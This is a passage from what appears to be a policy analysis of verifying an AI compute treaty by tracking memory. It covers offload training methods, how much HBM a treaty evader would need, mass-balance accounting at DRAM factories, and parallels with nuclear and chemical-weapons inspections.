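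Bare chips are a harder problem in accelerators that have no HBM. Crescent Island carries its LPDDR5X directly on the card, so neither a register of SOCAMMs nor an HBM count would include it. Nvidia also still uses some soldered LPDDR5X in the Vera Rubin rack, where the BlueField-4 networking module has 128 GB, according to Chu and colleagues. Micron sells loose LPDDR5X components of 8 to 64 GB for data centers. A treaty body could ask memory makers to report those sales separately from sales to phone companies, but it would have to trust the buyer's description of what the chips were for.

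## Training with data kept in ordinary server memory

Vera Rubin's LPDDR5X lets training software keep data in the server's main memory until the GPUs need it. Programmers have long used this technique, called offload, with ordinary DDR. With offload, a chip with little HBM can train a large model. If evaders can manage with less HBM per chip, an HBM count puts a weaker limit on how many chips they can build, so treaty drafters have to decide whether inspectors should count server memory too.

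### What training has to store

Training software stores the weights and, for each weight, a gradient, which indicates how to change the weight to reduce the model's errors. It also stores the optimizer state, two running averages per weight that determine how large each change should be. Finally, it stores activations, the intermediate results of each layer, which the processor reuses when it works backward through the model to compute the gradients.

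The processor calculates with 2-byte numbers, but the software also keeps a 4-byte copy of each weight, because rounding would otherwise erase small changes. Ren, Rajbhandari and colleagues (2021), in *ZeRO-Offload*, count 16 bytes per weight in all, not including activations. For a model with 70 billion weights, that gives:

| Data | Bytes per weight | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for calculation | 2 | 140 GB |
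| Gradients | 2 | 140 GB |
| Precise copy of the weights | 4 | 280 GB |
| Optimizer state | 8 | 560 GB |
| Total | 16 | 1,120 GB |

Other papers count slightly differently. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the precise copy of the weights and arrives at 840 GB. *ZeRO-Infinity* (Rajbhandari, Ruwase and colleagues, 2021) adds a precise copy of the gradients, for a total of 1,400 GB. Without offload, a developer would need 14 H100s, with 80 GB each, just to hold 1,120 GB.

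The memory needed for activations depends on how much text the model processes at once. *SuperOffload* (Lian, Ruwase and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model with 7 billion weights needs 112 GB for everything in the table, but 2 TB for activations if it trains on a million tokens at a time. Developers usually save only some activations and recompute the rest, which adds about a third to the arithmetic.

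### One training step with offload

ZeRO-Offload, software by Ren and colleagues, keeps the 2-byte weights on the GPU and moves the gradients, the optimizer state and the weight update to the CPU. They chose this split by comparing how much arithmetic each step needs. Running text through the model and back takes work proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, which only an accelerator can do quickly. Updating the weights takes a few operations per weight, however much text the model has read, so a CPU can manage it. With ZeRO-Offload, a single V100, a GPU from 2017 with 32 GB of HBM, could train a model with 13 billion weights, about ten times the previous limit.

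ZeRO-Infinity moves the weights off the GPU as well, either to main memory or to solid-state drives (SSDs). MegaTrain takes the same approach, and one of its training steps runs as follows:

1. The software copies the first layer's weights from main memory to the accelerator. While the accelerator computes that layer, the software copies the next one.
2. The accelerator runs the whole batch of text through each layer, saves the activations every few layers and discards the weights it has finished with.
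3. After the last layer, it measures the error in the model's predictions.
4. It then works backward. For each group of layers it loads the weights again, recomputes the activations it did not save, computes the gradients and sends them to main memory.
5. The CPU uses the gradients and the optimizer state to update the weights.

Copying one layer while computing another is important for training speed. When Yuan and colleagues turned this overlap off, training slowed by 31%. *Horizon-LM* (Yuan, Sun and Ye, 2026) gives the general condition that copying a layer must take no longer than computing the layer next to it.

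### Moving a 70-billion-weight model

In each training step, the accelerator receives the 2-byte weights three times (for the forward pass, recomputation and the backward pass) and sends the gradients back once. Each transfer moves 140 GB. PCIe Gen5 carries 64 GB/s in each direction. NVLink-C2C, which links the CPU and GPU in Nvidia's Grace Hopper chip, carries up to 450 GB/s in each direction, according to *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026).

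| | PCIe Gen5 | NVLink-C2C |
|---|---|---|
| One trip (140 GB) | 2.2 s | 0.3 s |
| All four trips, one after another | 8.8 s | 1.2 s |
| Tokens per step at which an H100 computes for as long as the trips take | about 15,500 | about 2,200 |

The last row follows from a formula by Rajbhandari and colleagues. If the software did not overlap copying and computing, the share of time spent computing would be

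efficiency = *T* × *B* ÷ (*T* × *B* + *S*),

where *T* is the number of tokens each accelerator processes per step, *B* the bandwidth of the link in bytes per second, and *S* the accelerator's speed in operations per second. At an efficiency of 50%, copying takes exactly as long as computing, so in theory software that overlaps the two loses nothing. The size of the model does not appear in the formula, because a larger model needs proportionally more of both.

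The table assumes that an H100 runs at its peak speed, which no chip sustains, so the real thresholds are lower. It also assumes that main memory can keep up with the link. *Understanding NVIDIA Grace-Blackwell Unified Memory Through Placement-Controlled Microbenchmarks* (2026) reports that on Nvidia's GB200, the successor to Grace Hopper, a GPU read the CPU's memory at only 304 GB/s. At that speed, each trip would take almost half a second.

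### What researchers have trained this way

Lian and colleagues found that ZeRO-Offload left a Grace Hopper GPU idle for 40% to 50% of each step. The CPU could not begin the update until it had received every gradient, because it first had to check them all for numerical errors and excessive size. Their program, SuperOffload, starts the update early and undoes it if the check fails. In a test with a 175-billion-weight model on 16 Grace Hopper chips, it undid only 93 updates between steps 1,000 and 80,000. SuperOffload ran up to 2.5 times as fast as ZeRO-Offload. For models small enough to train entirely on the GPU, it was also up to 67% faster than doing so, because moving the optimizer state out of HBM made room for larger batches.

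The newest program, OOM, trains mixture-of-experts models. These models suit offloading because the processor uses only a few experts for each token, but the software must store training data for all of them. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested OOM on H100s and on RTX 4090 gaming cards, which have no HBM.

| Software | Accelerators | Main memory | Largest model in the test | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
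| ZeRO-Offload (2021) | 1 V100 | DDR | 13 billion weights | 40 TFLOPS with 10 billion weights |
| ZeRO-Infinity (2021) | 512 V100s | DDR and SSDs | 32 trillion | over 25,000 TFLOPS in total |
| SuperOffload (2025) | 1 Grace Hopper | 480 GB LPDDR5X | 25 billion | 239 TFLOPS with 5 billion |
| MegaTrain (2026) | 1 Grace Hopper | 480 GB LPDDR5X | 32 billion | over 250 TFLOPS |
| MegaTrain (2026) | 1 RTX 3090 | 251 GB DDR4 | 14 billion | 30 TFLOPS, 341 tokens/s |
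| OOM (2026) | 4 H100s | about 2 TB | 122 billion | 10,900 tokens/s |
| OOM (2026) | 4 RTX 4090s | about 1 TB | 35 billion | 11,600 tokens/s |

MegaTrain trained a model with 120 billion weights on one H200 GPU in a server with 1.5 TB of main memory. At 12 bytes per weight, the model needs 1.44 TB, nearly all of that memory. Three rival programs ran out of main memory when trying to train MegaTrain's largest model on the same machine. With offload to main memory, the size of the largest trainable model depends mainly on how much DDR or LPDDR the server has.

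The method does not appear to make the trained models worse. Models that Yuan and colleagues trained with MegaTrain scored within a fraction of a percentage point of those trained with other software, and Yang and colleagues found that OOM's error on unseen text stayed within 0.11% of a standard program's.

Most of these tests used a handful of chips, and offload becomes harder in a large cluster. If 10,000 H100s each needed 15,500 tokens per step to keep computing during their PCIe transfers, the cluster would process 155 million tokens before each update, and Rajbhandari and colleagues warn that training converges poorly when batches get too large. In ZeRO-Infinity, each GPU fetches only a slice of each layer from main memory and gets the other slices from other GPUs, so the load on each PCIe link falls as the number of GPUs rises. The 512 V100s reached 40% of their peak speed this way.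 But the method depends on fast links between accelerators, which chips such as Crescent Island lack.

### Capacity and bandwidth

Offload makes up for a shortage of memory capacity, but not of bandwidth. The accelerator needs each layer's weights only briefly, so they can be kept in slower main memory the rest of the time. While it computes the layer, it reads weights and reads and writes activations much faster than main memory would allow. In the GB200 test, the GPU reached 3,963 GB/s from its own HBM, 13 times what it got from the CPU's memory. When a program used 25% more data than the GPU could hold and relied on the system to swap it in and out, bandwidth fell from over 4,600 GB/s to about 1,000 GB/s.

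Faster links will not close the gap soon. PCIe 7.0, two generations after the one in the example above, targets 256 GB/s in each direction, about a quarter of what one HBM3E stack supplies, according to *TRACE* (2025). The CPU could do the arithmetic itself, next to the DDR, but Yang and colleagues found that OOM was 26 to 63 times as fast as a program that computes a model's experts on a server CPU with special matrix circuits.

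The accelerator's local memory does not have to be HBM. With a model of 14 billion weights, MegaTrain reached 39% of peak speed on an A100 with HBM and 37% on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6. It reached only 21% on the RTX 3090, which has nearly the same peak speed as the A6000 but half the memory and half the PCIe bandwidth.

### Memory shared over CXL

A server has a limited number of memory slots, but the Compute Express Link (CXL) standard lets it use additional DRAM through its PCIe connections. The CPU reads this memory with ordinary instructions. The first version of CXL attached a memory device to a single server. Version 2.0 added switches, so several servers can share one pool of memory, and version 3.0 lets switches connect to each other, as *A CXL Memory Rack for Multi-Turn LLM Serving* (2026) explains.

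CXL memory is slower than memory in the server's own slots. A CPU typically waits 80 to 140 nanoseconds for data from local DRAM and 170 to 250 for data from a CXL card. A pool behind a switch takes longer. *Composable CXL Memory as a Kubernetes-Native Shared Memory for LLM Serving* (2026) reports 461 to 507 nanoseconds and about 28 GB/s, against 111 nanoseconds and 134 GB/s for local DRAM. *Beluga* (2025) reports a similar 26 GB/s for a GPU reading from a pool and attributes the bottleneck to the part of the CPU that handles PCIe traffic. At that speed, the four trips in the 70-billion-weight example would take about 22 seconds.

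Liaw and Chen (2025), in *Analysis and Optimized CXL-Attached Memory Allocation for Long-Context LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested offloading to memory on CXL cards. They fine-tuned models of 7 and 12 billion weights on one or two H100s, in a server with 128 GB of local DRAM and 512 GB on a CXL card. When the software spread the data evenly over both, training ran at 72% to 94% of its speed with local DRAM alone. The CPU's update slowed the most because it waits on many small reads. In a separate test, it took up to four times as long with its data in CXL memory. When they kept the optimizer's data in local DRAM and put only the activations and 2-byte copies on the card, the speed rose to between 86% and 99%. With two smaller cards instead of one, training lost at most 1% of its speed with local DRAM alone.

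Those cards were all in one server. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CXL-CCL*, trained an 8-billion-weight model on three servers that shared a 768 GB memory pool, and training ran 11% faster than over a 200 Gb/s data-center network. They used the pool to pass data between GPUs but did not store offloaded training data in it. A GPU could exchange data with the pool at only about 20 GB/s, so for now a shared pool is a poor place to keep weights that the GPU needs several times per step.

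CXL lets a server's accelerators use more memory than the modules in its slots provide, so inspectors cannot find the limit by checking those slots alone. An evader could buy memory cards separately or put a memory pool in another cabinet.

### How little HBM an evader could use

Yuan and colleagues measured how much GPU memory a model needed as they changed its shape. The software allocated 3.8 GB whether the model had 28 layers or 180. Wider layers needed more memory. With layers about as wide as those of a 72-billion-weight model, the software allocated 11 to 16 GB, a fifth or less of an H100's HBM.

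Training with so little memory is slower. OOM could train its 35-billion-weight model with 11.4 GiB on each H100, but a step took 8.48 seconds. When it kept some of the experts and their optimizer state on the GPUs, it used 64.8 GiB and a step took 5.02 seconds. An evader with only 11.4 GiB per chip would therefore need about 70% more chips to train at the same pace, if the work divided perfectly among them.

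These GPUs still had all their HBM stacks and so their full bandwidth. A chip with fewer stacks loses bandwidth along with capacity, so it is hard to use less of the older HBM. But one of Micron's 36 GB HBM4 stacks supplies about 84% of an H100's total bandwidth. A designer could plausibly pair an H100-class processor with a single HBM4 stack and keep the rest of the training data in DDR, although none of these experiments used such a chip. A cluster of such chips just above the draft agreement's computing limit would contain 17 stacks instead of 136. Counting HBM stacks would still reveal the chips, but the count would have to be accurate to within a few stacks.

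Existing accelerators offer no such saving because their memory stacks are already in the package. The evader would need a new processor design, a foundry to make it and a packaging plant to attach the stack. Under a treaty that counted advanced processors, the project could be detected at the foundry.

### Whether counting DDR would help

The 1,120 GB in the example would fit on nine 128 GB DDR5 modules. The H100 server that Yang and colleagues used has about 2 TB of memory, and companies also buy servers with that much for databases. A limit low enough to prevent offload would therefore cover a large share of ordinary servers. If inspectors counted DDR modules instead, they would have to notice nine missing ones.

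An evader who could not get the DDR could use SSDs, as ZeRO-Infinity allows, but the weight update would be slower. By Rajbhandari and colleagues' count, updating 70 billion weights moves 2.24 TB in and out of storage. That takes about 90 seconds at the 25 GB/s they give for a server's SSDs, compared with about 11 seconds at the 200 GB/s typical of DDR5. Larger batches would spread that delay over more computation. Controlling DDR would slow down some evaders, but it would require monitoring memory that nearly every business uses.

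Controls on accelerators already cover most of what offload makes possible, because offload doesn't add computing speed. One Grace Hopper chip running at 250 TFLOPS would need about 15 months to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft agreement starts to require approval. Offload does weaken the draft's limit of 1,280 GB of accelerator memory per cluster. OOM trained a model with 122 billion weights on four H100s, which have 320 GB of accelerator memory in total. Counting main memory toward the limit would not fix this, because a single server with 1.5 TB would then exceed it without any accelerators.

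Fine-tuning is harder to restrict. Yuan and colleagues built MegaTrain for people adapting an existing large model, which takes far less computation than training one from scratch. A month on one Grace Hopper chip is about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, well below any monitoring threshold in the draft. Restricting such work would require a much lower computing limit or control over who can obtain the weights.

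## The memory makers, and what counting their wafers would show

Inspectors could never keep track of the DDR in every company's servers, but nearly all of it comes from a small number of factories, most of them owned by the companies that make HBM. A treaty body could therefore try to measure memory at the source. It would verify how much DRAM each factory produces and check that the owner's declared shipments account for all of it, without deciding which kinds of DRAM matter for AI.

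### Who makes what

World DRAM revenue reached $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026), and the three HBM makers took most of it. CXMT came fourth with 9%, according to Counterpoint Research figures for the same quarter in 박's *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (2026). Three Taiwanese companies, Nanya, Winbond and PSMC, together had about 3%.

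| Company | Revenue share, third quarter of 2026 | HBM | GDDR7 | LPDDR5X and DDR5 | Main DRAM sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 37.8% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek, South Korea |
| SK hynix | 28.7% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Icheon and Cheongju, South Korea; Wuxi, China |
| Micron | 20.6% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Taichung and Taoyuan, Taiwan; Hiroshima, Japan; Manassas, United States |
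| CXMT | 9% | Not in volume | No | Yes | Hefei and Beijing, China |
| Nanya | 2.2% | No | No | Yes | New Taipei, Taiwan |
| Winbond | 0.8% | No | No | No | Taichung and Kaohsiung, Taiwan |
| PSMC | 0.1% | No | No | No | Hsinchu, Taiwan |

Winbond and PSMC mostly make older kinds of DRAM, such as DDR4, for products that don't need the latest memory. PSMC also makes DRAM for other companies, but its share includes only chips it sells under its own name.

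Extending a treaty from HBM to GDDR7 would add no companies, since the same three firms are the only established makers of both. Extending it to LPDDR5X and DDR5 would add CXMT and Nanya. The four largest companies make DRAM at about 11 sites in South Korea, China, Taiwan, Japan and the United States, some with several factories (fabs). *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) also counts Samsung's and SK hynix's Chinese plants in China's memory output, but Samsung's makes flash storage, not DRAM.

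Revenue is a poor guide to where inspectors would have to work. Rißka's *DRAM-Ausbaupläne im Detail* cites an estimate by the investment research firm Citrini that the four largest makers will be able to process about 2 million wafers a month by the end of 2026. TechSpot's *Chinese memory maker CXMT's output has grown from 40,000 to 720,000 wafers* (2026) says CXMT will have 350,000 to 375,000 of those, which is comparable to Micron's capacity. CXMT would have about 18% of the four companies' wafers, but it earns less than half as much as Micron because it sells no HBM in volume and gets fewer bits from each wafer.

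### Few factories, many buyers

A new DRAM factory is very hard to hide. Nanya's next one, in northern Taiwan, will cost about $17 billion, according to TrendForce's *Nanya Tech Sees Memory Market to Reach Record US$800B in 2026* (2026). Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a covert factory for frontier AI chips today, because the plant would be too large and complex. Scher and Thiergart also think a covert chip supply chain would be very difficult to build. These judgments probably apply to modern DRAM too, since its makers use many of the same machines. A treaty body could therefore start with a nearly complete list of factories.

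It would be hard to respond to a discrepancy in a DRAM factory's records. Halting production, Koopmanschap and Barten's last resort, would mainly hurt AI developers if the factory made accelerators, but it would hurt almost everyone if the factory made DRAM. Joseph Wu, a senior vice president at Nanya whom TrendForce cites, expects HBM to make up nearly 10% of demand for DRAM bits in 2026, and conventional server memory more than 40%. The remaining half goes into phones, PCs, cars and other products. Closing Samsung's fabs over an accounting discrepancy would cut off the largest supplier to all of these industries, so the threat would not be credible.

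The location of the factories adds a political problem. Four of the seven companies in the table make DRAM in Taiwan, which China regards as its own territory and most governments do not recognize as a state. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, works around this by inspecting nuclear material in Taiwan under a 1971 agreement that includes the United States. A memory treaty could copy that arrangement, but China would have to accept it.

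### A mass balance for a memory factory

A DRAM factory makes hundreds of identical dies on each wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimeters across. Its output is

output = wafers × good dies per wafer × capacity per die.

Suppose a plant processes 100,000 wafers a month, each with room for 1,350 dies of 2 GB. If 80% of the dies work, each wafer yields 1,080 good ones, or 2.16 terabytes (TB), and the plant makes 216 million GB a month, or 216 petabytes (PB). Inspectors would compare this with the owner's declarations:

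unaccounted memory = opening stock + output − shipments − closing stock.

If the declarations were honest and the measurements perfect, the result would be zero. A positive result would mean that chips had left the factory without appearing in the shipping records, or that a measurement was wrong.

Inspectors could count wafers accurately. Wafers move through a fab in sealed carriers, usually 25 at a time, and the fab's software records each carrier at every step. Inspectors could install their own cameras or counters where wafers enter the line and compare the total with purchases of blank wafers, most of which come from five suppliers. Scher and Thiergart rate fab inspections that use cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits as feasible within a year, assuming governments act with the urgency the United States showed after the September 11 attacks.

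They are less sure about tracking raw materials, because they don't know whether the materials are specific enough to AI. This concern largely doesn't apply to a count of all DRAM, since the blank wafers don't have to be specific to AI. But at a site that also makes flash storage, inspectors would have to verify how many wafers went to each product.

Capacity per die is also easy to check. Inspectors could buy chips on the open market and measure them, as commercial laboratories already do. The number of good dies per wafer is the hardest term in the equation to check. The maker tests every die on the wafer and usually again after packaging, so precise records exist, but the maker produces and keeps them.

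Inspectors would also have to count unfinished wafers as stock. A DRAM wafer spends about three months in the factory, so the example plant has roughly 300,000 unfinished wafers at any time. Once finished, they could hold about 650 PB, or three months of output. Stopping the line for a physical count would be extremely expensive, so inspectors would depend on the factory's tracking software and spot checks of individual carriers.

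### Yield

Yield is the share of dies that work. If the example plant declared a yield of 80% but achieved 81%, it would make 2.7 PB a month of good memory that appeared in no record, which is only 1.25% of its declared output.

Yields normally vary by more than one percentage point, especially on a new manufacturing process. *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026) explains that yields on a new process start low and improve as engineers gain experience, so output rises even if the number of wafers stays the same. A maker could cheat by reporting that its yield was improving more slowly than it really was. To disprove the report, inspectors would need the machines' test records and a way to show that nobody had edited them.

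Defective dies are another weak point. Makers can sell some partly faulty dies at reduced capacity and scrap the rest. A die recorded as scrap could still be usable, so inspectors would have to watch the scrap being destroyed or test samples of it.

The balance also depends on which process a plant uses. A wafer from Samsung's newest process, 1c, produces about 70% more bits than one from its older 1a process at the same yield, according to Patel and colleagues. If a plant declared all its wafers as 1a but ran them as 1c, over 40% of its real bit output would go undeclared. Inspectors could catch mislabeling on that scale by examining a few dies under a microscope, but a small mislabeled batch would be harder to find.

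Counting wafers without knowing which process made them would become less useful every year. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26* forecasts that the three largest makers will increase supply in 2026 and 2027 mainly by moving to newer processes, while starting only modestly more wafers.

Inspectors also cannot infer a factory's production from its capacity. Patel and colleagues report that DRAM makers use about 95% of their capacity in a boom but sometimes as little as 50% in a slump. During a slump, a plant could run undeclared wafers on machines that its owner had declared idle. In a shortage, it would have few idle machines, and the company would lose a high-priced sale for each chip it diverted.

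### Lines that switch products

The mix of products matters because each kind of DRAM takes a different amount of wafer area per bit. Per gigabyte, HBM uses four times as much wafer capacity as standard DRAM, and GDDR7 uses 1.7 times as much, according to industry figures in TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025). TechInsights' *The DRAM Supply Gap That Years of Spending Cannot Close* (2026) gives three times for HBM. HBM uses more because its dies need room for vertical connections and makers lose more dies in stacking. A treaty body that used the wrong multiplier could misjudge a plant's HBM output by a third.

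Makers can switch between products because the same production lines make HBM and standard DRAM (S&P Global, 2026). DDR5 and LPDDR5X can share a manufacturing process and differ mainly in the circuits around the memory cells. A maker switches between them by loading a different set of masks, the templates that print the circuits, and the new product comes out about three months later. Switching to HBM also requires equipment for connecting and stacking the dies.

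Companies do this for ordinary commercial reasons. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* notes that Micron was moving its production toward server DRAM, which earns higher margins. I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* describes a smaller maker that moved capacity to DDR4 in late 2025 because prices for that older memory had risen sharply. A treaty body therefore could not treat a sudden change of product as suspicious, and would have to accept new declarations every month.

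Mislabeling wafers could hide more memory than understating yield could. If the example plant ran DDR5 on wafers that it declared as HBM, each wafer would produce about 2.16 TB of good memory, but the plant would record only 0.54 TB, leaving 1.62 TB out of the balance. Inspectors should be able to detect this, because DDR5 wafers would skip the equipment that makes HBM's vertical connections.

The reverse, secretly making HBM on wafers declared as DDR5, would leave the plant with too few DDR5 chips to match its declaration. Making 12.8 PB of HBM this way, enough for 100,000 accelerators with 128 GB each, would take about 24,000 wafers and leave a DDR5 shortfall of about 51 PB. That is 2% of the example plant's yearly output, and the owner could explain it by reporting a yield of 78.4% instead of 80%. The stacking line would be much stronger evidence than the shortfall.

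Inspectors would have to count HBM stacks as well as bits, because even an accurate bit count would not determine the number of accelerators. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (August 2026) reported that Nvidia was considering stacks of 8 dies instead of 12 for its Rubin Ultra GPU, partly because DRAM was scarce. The same number of dies would then make 50% more stacks, which could equip 50% more GPUs if the number of stacks per GPU stayed the same.

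### 100,000 accelerators in the world's output

The same 12.8 PB can be used to test whether a count of all DRAM would detect a serious violation. Nvidia planned 128 GB of GDDR7 for each Rubin CPX, and at that amount 12.8 PB would supply 100,000 accelerators without HBM. If each were only as fast as an H100, together they could reach the draft agreement's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about three hours.

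TrendForce, citing the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, reports an estimate of 40 exabytes (EB, or billion GB) for world DRAM capacity in 2026. The 12.8 PB is 0.032% of that. By Wu's figure of nearly 10%, HBM makes up about 4 EB of the total, and 12.8 PB is 0.32% of HBM capacity.

Citrini puts the four largest makers' capacity at 2 million wafers a month, or 24 million a year. Dividing the 40 EB by 24 million wafers gives an average of 1.7 TB per wafer. HBM lowers the average because it takes four times the wafer area per bit. If HBM is 10% of output in bits, a wafer of standard DRAM must hold about 2.2 TB, nearly the same as in the example plant. A wafer of GDDR7 would then hold about 1.3 TB and a wafer of HBM about 0.54 TB. These figures are rough because Citrini's wafer number is a theoretical maximum for the end of the year and leaves out the smaller makers.

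| | All DRAM | HBM alone |
|---|---|---|
| World output in 2026 | about 40 EB | about 4 EB |
| 12.8 PB as a share of it | 0.032% | 0.32% |
| Wafers needed for 12.8 PB | 5,900 as DDR5 or LPDDR5X; 10,000 as GDDR7 | 23,600 |
| Time the four largest makers need to process that many | 2 hours; 4 hours | 9 hours |
| Size of a 1% accounting error | 400 PB | 40 PB |
| Accelerators that the error could equip | 3.1 million | 310,000 |

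To notice the missing 12.8 PB, the treaty body would have to account for all the world's DRAM to within about 0.03%, and much more closely to be confident that the gap was real. An error of 1% would be 31 times the missing amount.

Outside estimates are not nearly that accurate. 박 reports Counterpoint's figures for the third quarter of 2026 as about $200 billion of revenue at an average of $1.90 per gigabit, which implies sales of about 13 EB, or 53 EB a year. Commercial Times's December 2025 estimate was 40 EB a year. Some of the gap may come from growth since then, but it is about 1,000 times the 12.8 PB. Company accounts would not help much either, because at $1.90 per gigabit, 12.8 PB is worth about $195 million, or 0.3% of Samsung's DRAM revenue for the quarter.

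A balance for a single plant would be more sensitive than a balance for the world. If someone took all 12.8 PB from the example plant in one month, 6% of that month's output would be missing, which inspectors would probably notice. The loss would be 0.5% if spread over a year, and 0.05% if spread over a year and ten such plants. Checking each plant's balance every month would therefore force an evader to work slowly or involve several factories, and each extra month or factory would add people who might report the diversion.

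Small lines would be a risk too, because a research line could make 5,900 wafers in a year at about 500 a month. A treaty would have to require companies to declare their research lines and count those wafers like any others.

The HBM column is better by a factor of ten, but a 1% error would still hide enough memory for 310,000 accelerators. With HBM, however, inspectors do not have to rely on a balance of bits. If every stack held 36 GB, world HBM output for 2026 would be about 110 million stacks. All of them go through packaging plants, so inspectors could count them one by one and check their serial numbers against the memory makers' records. World output of all DRAM, by contrast, would be about 20 billion 2 GB dies.

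DRAM makers commonly program an identifier into each die, and a database could hold 20 billion of them. But if the makers filled in the database, they could leave out any die they wanted to hide. For HBM, the packaging plant's records provide an independent check. Ordinary chips often lack one because many buyers never read the identifiers.

Counting will become harder as the industry grows. TrendForce projects that HBM shipments, measured in bits, will increase by 50% to 60% in 2027, so the same 12.8 PB would then be about 0.2% of output. Citrini expects the four largest makers' capacity to reach as much as 4.8 million wafers a month by the end of 2030.

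A balance of bits could not plausibly be accurate enough to detect the diversion of memory for a cluster at the draft agreement's threshold. Such a cluster has 1,280 GB of memory, which takes less than one wafer of standard DRAM, or between two and three wafers of HBM. Even a perfect balance would reveal only memory that left the factory undeclared, and an evader could instead buy chips that the maker had properly declared.

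### What inspectors would learn

Yield and bits per wafer largely determine what a gigabyte costs to make, and DRAM makers keep them secret. A rival who knew them could tell how far it could cut prices before Samsung or Micron lost money. A customer who knew the product mix could tell which memory would be scarce next quarter and bargain accordingly.

Analysts already sell estimates of this information. The catalog for Yole Group's *Market Monitor* lists industry wafer production, the mix of manufacturing processes, and bits per wafer relative to the leading maker. A treaty body would hold the actual figures for each factory, which would be much more valuable. South Korea would be especially wary, because Chinese inspectors or their colleagues might see data from Samsung's current lines. In 2025 a Seoul court imprisoned a former Samsung manager for passing DRAM manufacturing secrets to CXMT.

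Inspectors could reduce this exposure by waiting to count good dies until the wafers leave the testing machines. They would then not need to know how many dies had failed or which process had made them. However, they could no longer compare the wafers entering with the chips leaving, which is their best protection against dies that bypass the counter.

Another option is for the testing machines to send their counts to a sealed computer that both sides trust, which would add up the totals and give inspectors only the size of any discrepancy. This computer would be much easier to design than one that monitors AI training, since it only has to add and subtract. The remaining problem would be proving that every testing machine was connected to it.

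### Nuclear material

The IAEA has used this kind of accounting for decades. Governments report how much nuclear material each plant receives, holds and ships, and inspectors check the records and take their own measurements. The agency calls any difference between the recorded and measured amounts "material unaccounted for". It plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough for one nuclear explosive, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium.

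Nuclear inspectors can count the sealed fuel assemblies that hold the uranium at a power reactor, so a single missing assembly is a serious matter. At a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used fuel to recover plutonium, they have to measure liquids and powders, and some error always remains. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1% of the material that passes through such a plant. Japan's Rokkasho plant could separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year at its design capacity, so 1% would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

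If the significant quantity were the memory in the 100,000 accelerators, a 1% error would be about 3 times that quantity for HBM and 31 times for all DRAM. HBM accounting would thus start from a better position than plutonium accounting at Rokkasho, even before anyone counted individual stacks, while accounting for all DRAM would start from a worse one. If the significant quantity were the memory of a single covered cluster, both ratios would be in the tens of thousands or higher.

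At large reprocessing plants, IAEA inspectors supplement the material balance with cameras, seals and their own instruments, and they calculate balances much more often than once a year. The effort is worthwhile because few such plants exist and the material is so dangerous. There are few DRAM factories too, so a treaty could afford the equipment. But the same inspectors would usually find more at a plant that makes or packages advanced processors, because there are far fewer of these processors than memory chips.

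### Mass-market chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer parallel to controls on DDR and LPDDR, because it covers chemicals that industry uses in enormous quantities. Phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War, is now used to make common plastics, and companies produce millions of tonnes of it a year. The convention's drafters sorted chemicals into three lists, or schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them, rather than trying to account for every tonne.

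Phosgene is on Schedule 3. A plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year must be declared, and a site that makes more than 200 tonnes is open to inspection. Inspectors check whether the plant's activities match its declaration and look especially for nerve agents and other Schedule 1 chemicals, which have almost no civilian use. They do not try to trace the phosgene to its final buyers. Each country can receive only a limited number of inspections a year, so most plants are rarely inspected.

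A memory treaty could treat HBM like a Schedule 1 chemical and other DRAM like phosgene. Makers would declare their yearly output of DDR, LPDDR and GDDR, and inspectors would visit to check for undeclared HBM production. Inspectors could look for HBM's special equipment without a precise count of bits. Approximate wafer totals would still help them decide where to go first, such as a plant that bought many more wafers than its declared products needed.

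Thousands of chemical plants are open to inspection worldwide, which is why the Chemical Weapons Convention needs tonnage thresholds. There are so few DRAM factories that a treaty could require every one, however small, to submit declarations. But small quantities matter more with memory. An army would need many tonnes of phosgene to fight with it, so a plant below the convention's 30-tonne threshold could not contribute much. One wafer holds enough memory for a covered cluster, so a factory below any production threshold could still supply a cluster.

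## CXMT and China's own supply of DDR5 and LPDDR5X

Any system of declared memory factories would have to include CXMT, the only one of the four largest DRAM makers based in China. CXMT makes DDR5 and LPDDR5X, which developers use for offload, and Intel puts LPDDR5X on its Crescent Island GPU. In 2025 CXMT made 97% of its sales in greater China, according to Morningstar's *An analysis of CXMT's prospects ahead of its IPO*. Its fabs would be fairly easy to inspect if China joined a treaty, but if China stayed out, it would have its own supply of both kinds of memory whatever other governments did.

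### What CXMT makes

Zhu Yiming, a chip designer who had worked in Silicon Valley, started CXMT in 2016 with the city government of Hefei. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) traces its technology to Qimonda, a German DRAM maker that went bankrupt in 2009. CXMT licensed Qimonda's patents and hired some of its engineers, and later recruited heavily in South Korea and Taiwan. Hefei kept funding CXMT through almost a decade of losses, and state investors still hold more than 30% of the company.

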